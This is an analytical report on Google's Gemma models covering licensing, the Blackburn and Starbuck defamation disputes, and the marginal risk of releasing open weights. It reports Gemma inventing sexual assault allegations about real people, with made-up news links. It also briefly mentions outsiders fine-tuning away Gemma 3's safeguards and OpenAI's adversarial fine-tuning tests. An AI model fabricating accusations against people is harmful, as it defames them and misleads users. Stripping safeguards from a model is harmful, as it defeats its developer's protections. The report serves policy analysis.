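The licence has most influence over companies that Google can identify, because they have customers and assets to lose and Google can sue them or require them to delete their models. This may deter a firm from selling a sexual chatbot or an automatic hiring system, even where the law allows them. The threat is much less likely to prevent severe harm. Someone planning a biological attack already risks a long prison sentence, and is unlikely to stop because Google could also sue for breach of contract.

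Google also has to discover the breach and find out who is responsible. Despite the licence's words "remotely or otherwise", it has no technical means of stopping an anonymous user who runs Gemma 3 offline.

The licence's legal basis is also uncertain because, as RedMonk pointed out, copyright may not apply to a model's numerical weights. Without copyright, Google would have to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who have agreed to the terms. Gemma's terms treat use as agreement, but someone who received the weights from a stranger without notice of the terms could argue that they never accepted them.

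### Gemma 4 and Apache 2.0

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a widely used licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved. Google said it chose the licence to give developers autonomy to build on the models as they saw fit, control to run them privately, and clarity about their rights without the need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". People could already run Gemma 3 privately, so the new licence mainly affected autonomy and clarity. Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* carried an Ars Technica report that Google had acknowledged developers' frustration with AI licensing.

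Competition probably contributed too. According to Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, laboratories, mostly Chinese, had set the standard for better licences over the previous one to two years. The newsletter predicted that the change would greatly increase adoption, because mid-sized and large companies are slower to take up a model that needs legal approval.

Apache 2.0 still requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files. But the Prohibited Use Policy does not apply to downloaded copies of Gemma 4, and developers do not have to impose use restrictions on others. Google also gave up its claim over models trained on Gemma's output, its right to restrict use, and its power to demand deletion when someone misuses the model.

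The company DeepReinforce built its coding model, Ornith-1.0, on Gemma 4 and the Chinese model Qwen 3.5, both licensed under Apache 2.0. It released Ornith-1.0 under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, judged the licences compatible. If DeepReinforce had started from Gemma 3, it would have had to attach Google's use restrictions to the model.

The new licence would also remove the main obstacle to the EU exemption. But the licence does not require Google to publish its training data. In 2026, Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People who use Gemma 4 on Google's servers still have to follow Google's usage rules, according to a reply to Dawid_M on Google's developer forum, in *GEMMA API. Important question*.

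When Google announced the change, it did not explain why a more capable model did not need the restrictions it had defended in 2024 as part of a responsible release. Google may have concluded that the restrictions did little to prevent serious misuse, but the reasons it gave were all about what developers need.

The older models remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026). These terms, which Google revised the day before Gemma 4 came out, direct Gemma 4 users to that model's own licence and keep the earlier obligations for the other models. A company that builds on Gemma 3 or Gemma 3n today still has to pass on the use restrictions, and Google can still order it to delete the model if it doesn't.

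## What Google could control after release, and how much risk it added

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, reported that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google withdrew the model from AI Studio, the website where anyone could try it in a browser, but kept it available to developers. Google could not change copies people had already downloaded.

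### Senator Blackburn's complaint

At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Blackburn raised false statements that Gemma had generated about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Google's representative replied that "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, were a known problem and that the company was working to reduce them. Blackburn (2025) described a second case in a letter to Google's chief executive the next day. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma produced a story about a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign and added links to news articles that did not exist. Nobody had made such an accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998.

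Google said it had built Gemma "specifically for the developer and research community", not for consumers or factual questions, as Nusca reported in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025). Google withdrew the model from AI Studio because non-developers had been asking it factual questions, according to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. Developers could still use it through Google's API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

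Gemma 3 27B scored 10.0% on the factual questions in SimpleQA, against 44.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google published both figures at launch, which supports part of this defence, because a developer who read them would know not to rely on the model's memory. But a low score does not excuse an invented answer, since a model can decline to answer. Google had tried to encourage this by including examples of hedging and refusal in the fine-tuning data to reduce hallucinations, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. The defence also overlooks members of the public who use developers' products and may never learn which model they are talking to.

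Blackburn rejected Google's explanation on 21 November. Her office published extracts from her reply in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She argued that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about the same weights in hundreds of other applications, and reported that Gemini did not fabricate an accusation when asked the same question. In her view, this proved that the harm came from Google's choices, and calling Gemma a developer model amounted to admitting that Google had released it without safeguards it knew how to build.

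She was right about the downloaded copies. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence because it rests on one question put to a larger model, which Google hosts and can supplement with web search or an output filter. Google could have trained Gemma to decline more questions about real people, but it could not have forced anyone to keep that behaviour. Her original request that Google "remove the defamatory material from Gemma" would be difficult to carry out with any language model. Gemma probably generated the story word by word, so there may be no stored passage to delete.

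Blackburn also alleged a consistent bias against conservatives. The two cases don't establish this, because she offered no comparison with Gemma's answers about other politicians. A model with little factual knowledge could invent stories about people of any party, though it could still be biased in which stories it invents.

Neither her first letter nor the published extracts from the second give a version number. Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n were Google's newest general-purpose Gemma models at the time, so one of them is the most likely source. The SimpleQA scores are for Gemma 3 27B, which may not be the model that produced the answer.

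### The Starbuck lawsuit

Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware on 22 October 2025, a week before the hearing. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025), attributes a series of false statements from August 2025 to "Gemma", again without a version number. They included invented accusations of sexual abuse, supported by invented news reports. The complaint describes Gemma as a tool powered by Gemini, although Gemma is a separate family of models.

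The 22 statements for which Starbuck seeks damages from Google all date from August to October 2025. Google responded that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, Gemini's predecessor, which it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also presents the case as about Bard, but the earlier Bard answers matter mainly as evidence of what Google already knew.

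On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, she had to accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and ask only whether Starbuck could conceivably win, so she did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone. The two sides can now start collecting evidence.

As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Google responds that it warned users about errors. In 2025, a Georgia court accepted similar warnings as part of OpenAI's defence, but only after seeing evidence of what users were shown. Adams left the question for later.

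Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak. His figure of 2,843,917 people who received false information comes from an answer by Google's AI, and a language model does not normally have access to a count of its users. Adams allowed the figure because she could not rule it out without evidence.

If Starbuck wins because Google ignored his warnings, companies will have a stronger reason to act on complaints about models they host. The same rule would be difficult to apply to a downloaded copy of Gemma, because Google might be unable to correct the copy and the person running it might never hear of the complaint. In his lawsuit, Starbuck treats Gemma as a tool that Google hosts, so the case may leave this problem unresolved.

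### The argument that Gemma 3 added little risk

False answers about public figures are a harm that Gemma can cause without any malicious user. Google's main argument for releasing Gemma 3 concerned deliberate misuse as well. The Gemma Team wrote that, given the larger and more powerful open models already available, the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape". This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

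1. A release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it gives people abilities they could not already get from other models, books or the web.
2. In March 2025 anyone could already download larger and more capable models.
3. People planning serious harm would choose the most capable model they could get, so a weaker one would give them nothing new.
4. Nobody can recall the larger models, so withholding Gemma 3 would not take any ability away from these people.
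5. Gemma 3 therefore added almost no risk, and even modest benefits would justify releasing it.

The team stated only that larger models existed and that its conclusion followed, but connecting the two requires something like the other steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, supports the general approach. It accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, and it recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier. Z.AI has an interest in the question because it releases open-weight models itself.

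The Gemma Team wrote that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma and promised to investigate any that arrived. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because people who misuse a private copy have no reason to tell Google.

The evidence that larger models were also more capable is weaker than Google's wording suggests. In the team's published Chatbot Arena results, DeepSeek-R1 was the only open-weight model ranked above Gemma 3 27B. Other models could still have been better at science or hacking, which Arena does not measure. But the team chose not to compare its benchmark scores with those of other companies' models, because differences in test settings could make the comparison unfair. Although this caution is sensible for a table of benchmarks, it means the report contains no measurement of the difference in capability on which its claim about risk depends.

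### Why the added risk may not be negligible

Every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others' models. Suppose each new open model is only 2% more useful to an attacker than the best existing one. Each increase looks negligible, but after twenty releases the best model is nearly 50% more useful than at the start. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that small increases can add up, and advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. To catch this, developers could compare each new model with a fixed point, such as the models available two years earlier, as well as with its latest competitors.

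The argument also assumes that anyone who can download a model can use it, but many people cannot run the largest ones. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Gemma 3 27B, compressed in the same way, fits on a gaming graphics card. Someone without a data centre can rent computers or use a hosted copy of the larger model, but then another company may be able to notice misuse and stop it. For someone who wants to work privately on ordinary hardware, Gemma 3 should be compared with earlier models of similar size. Gemma 3 27B scored about eight points higher than Gemma 2 27B on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, so the new release did add some capability, but both scores are low enough that the addition was probably small.

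Fine-tuning also makes risk harder to assess. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that outsiders had removed safeguards from Gemma 3. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes from research on other models that a safety evaluation of the original is weak evidence of the safety of modified versions. Tests of a model with its refusals in place can miss abilities that those refusals hide, as well as abilities that further training could restore or add. An assessment of marginal risk should therefore compare the most capable modified version of the new model with the most capable modified versions of its rivals.

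OpenAI attempted a comparison of this kind before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It tested them after adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model to behave as a malicious user might want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger model came close to OpenAI's best hosted model on one assessment of biological risk, and that other leading open-weight models performed similarly. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and went ahead with it.

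OpenAI's finding is less comforting than Google's but more useful, because outsiders can see how the company reached it and argue about whether the added risk was acceptable. OpenAI had more reason to run an expensive assessment, since gpt-oss was much closer to the frontier than Gemma 3. Google could still have run a smaller version of that assessment on the 27B model, which would have tested its claim directly and might well have supported it.

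### What the release made possible

A small added risk can be worth accepting if the benefits are large enough. The Gemma Team wrote that it would release models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks". Its report names one socially beneficial application, Google's own ShieldGemma 2. The Bulgarian and Southeast Asian models that other developers built from Gemma are better examples.

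Open weights also benefit safety research, some of which requires access to the weights and to the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. A company's API does not usually provide these. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a set of tools for studying these internal computations in Gemma 3. Researchers can use such tools to look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, change them and observe how the model's answers change. Someone studying hallucinations could check whether a model's internal activity differs when it invents a person's biography.

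Open weights can also help defenders of computer systems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that defenders can adapt a model to their own network and run it on their own machines. Testers can also attack an open-weight model with the same tools that real attackers would use. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers is disputed. Zhang cites early polling of experts, which suggests a growing consensus that attackers may benefit more in the short term. This evidence concerns AI and open weights generally, and Gemma 3 was fairly weak at programming.

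If Google measures risk by what Gemma 3 added to existing models, it should measure benefits in the same way. Researchers and companies could already download DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, so they would have had many of the advantages of open weights without Gemma. Gemma 3 mostly added strong performance at a size that ordinary hardware could run, along with image input and wide language coverage. Its small size helps university laboratories, but it also helps people who want to avoid a hosting company's attention. It is hard to argue that Gemma 3 mattered a great deal for the first group and not at all for the second. The more plausible defence is that it was useful for many legitimate purposes but too weak to help much with a serious attack.

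### Gemma 4 and the limits of the argument

That defence depends on the model being weak, and Gemma 4 is much stronger. The table compares Gemma 3 27B with the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models, using results from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Gemma 4 can reason at length before answering, which accounts for some of the improvement.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
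|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 37.5% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Terminal Bench Hard (tasks on a computer's command line) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 36.0% |

E2B, which Google designed for small devices, roughly matches the 2025 model on science and beats it at mathematics and programming. The 31B model's science score is also well above the 64.7% of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google kept on its own servers in early 2025. In compressed form, the 31B model needs 19.2 gigabytes for its weights and 1.1 for a cache of 32,000 tokens, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, unlike Gemma 3 27B with a cache of that length.

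The premise about larger open models has remained true. In the Arena ranking of 19 June 2026, seven entries for larger open-weight models, with between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, ranked above Gemma 4 31B. Google could therefore have repeated its claim about a negligible effect almost word for word, although Gemma 4 is far more capable than Gemma 3. The Gemma 4 report does not repeat it. Because the argument works equally well for both models, a developer cannot use it to judge when open models in general have become too dangerous to release.

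Google now relies more on testing. Google DeepMind writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". According to its report, every size of model produced "minimal policy violations" in automated and human tests run without safety filters. The report also describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals, but gives no violation rates.

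The report's section on safety evaluations gives no results on knowledge of CBRN weapons or on cyberattacks. The report's phrase "the same evaluations" may include Google's tests for severe risks, since the report also says that the company upheld its Frontier Safety Framework. But readers can't tell which tests Google ran on Gemma 4, or how it accounted for users' ability to modify the model. Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the model had improved in science and mathematics. By the same reasoning, Gemma 4, which scores twice as high on GPQA Diamond, needs a more thorough test and a published result.

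### The policy debate in 2026

Blackburn and Starbuck named Gemma in their complaints, but most of the wider debate is about open weights in general. It depends heavily on how far the best downloadable models lag behind the best hosted ones. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the gap is between six months and a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated that estimate. This gives governments and companies little time to prepare between first seeing an ability in a hosted model and the release of a downloadable model with a similar ability. Gemma models lag further behind because they are small. Gemma 4 31B came out about fourteen months after the version of Gemini 2.0 Pro that it beats on GPQA Diamond.

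In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts, the agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved. MAIAM proposes keeping open weights for less capable models and limiting access to the most powerful ones to identified and approved users. Models like Gemma 4 31B are difficult cases for this scheme because they are well behind the leading systems of their own year but ahead of those that companies kept closed a year or so earlier.

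Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to approved security partners, then opened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI helped to write, the company chose this order because of the risk of misuse. Hosted access gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for everyone. Google could have discovered false accusations against public figures this way, but only if it had looked for them.

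Some American politicians are more worried about relying on Chinese models. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and urged the country to build up its own open models. Gemma is an obvious candidate because it is American and companies can run it on their own hardware. A year earlier Blackburn, also a Republican, had told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google cannot shut down a model once its weights are public, so it has to decide whether to accept the risk before release.
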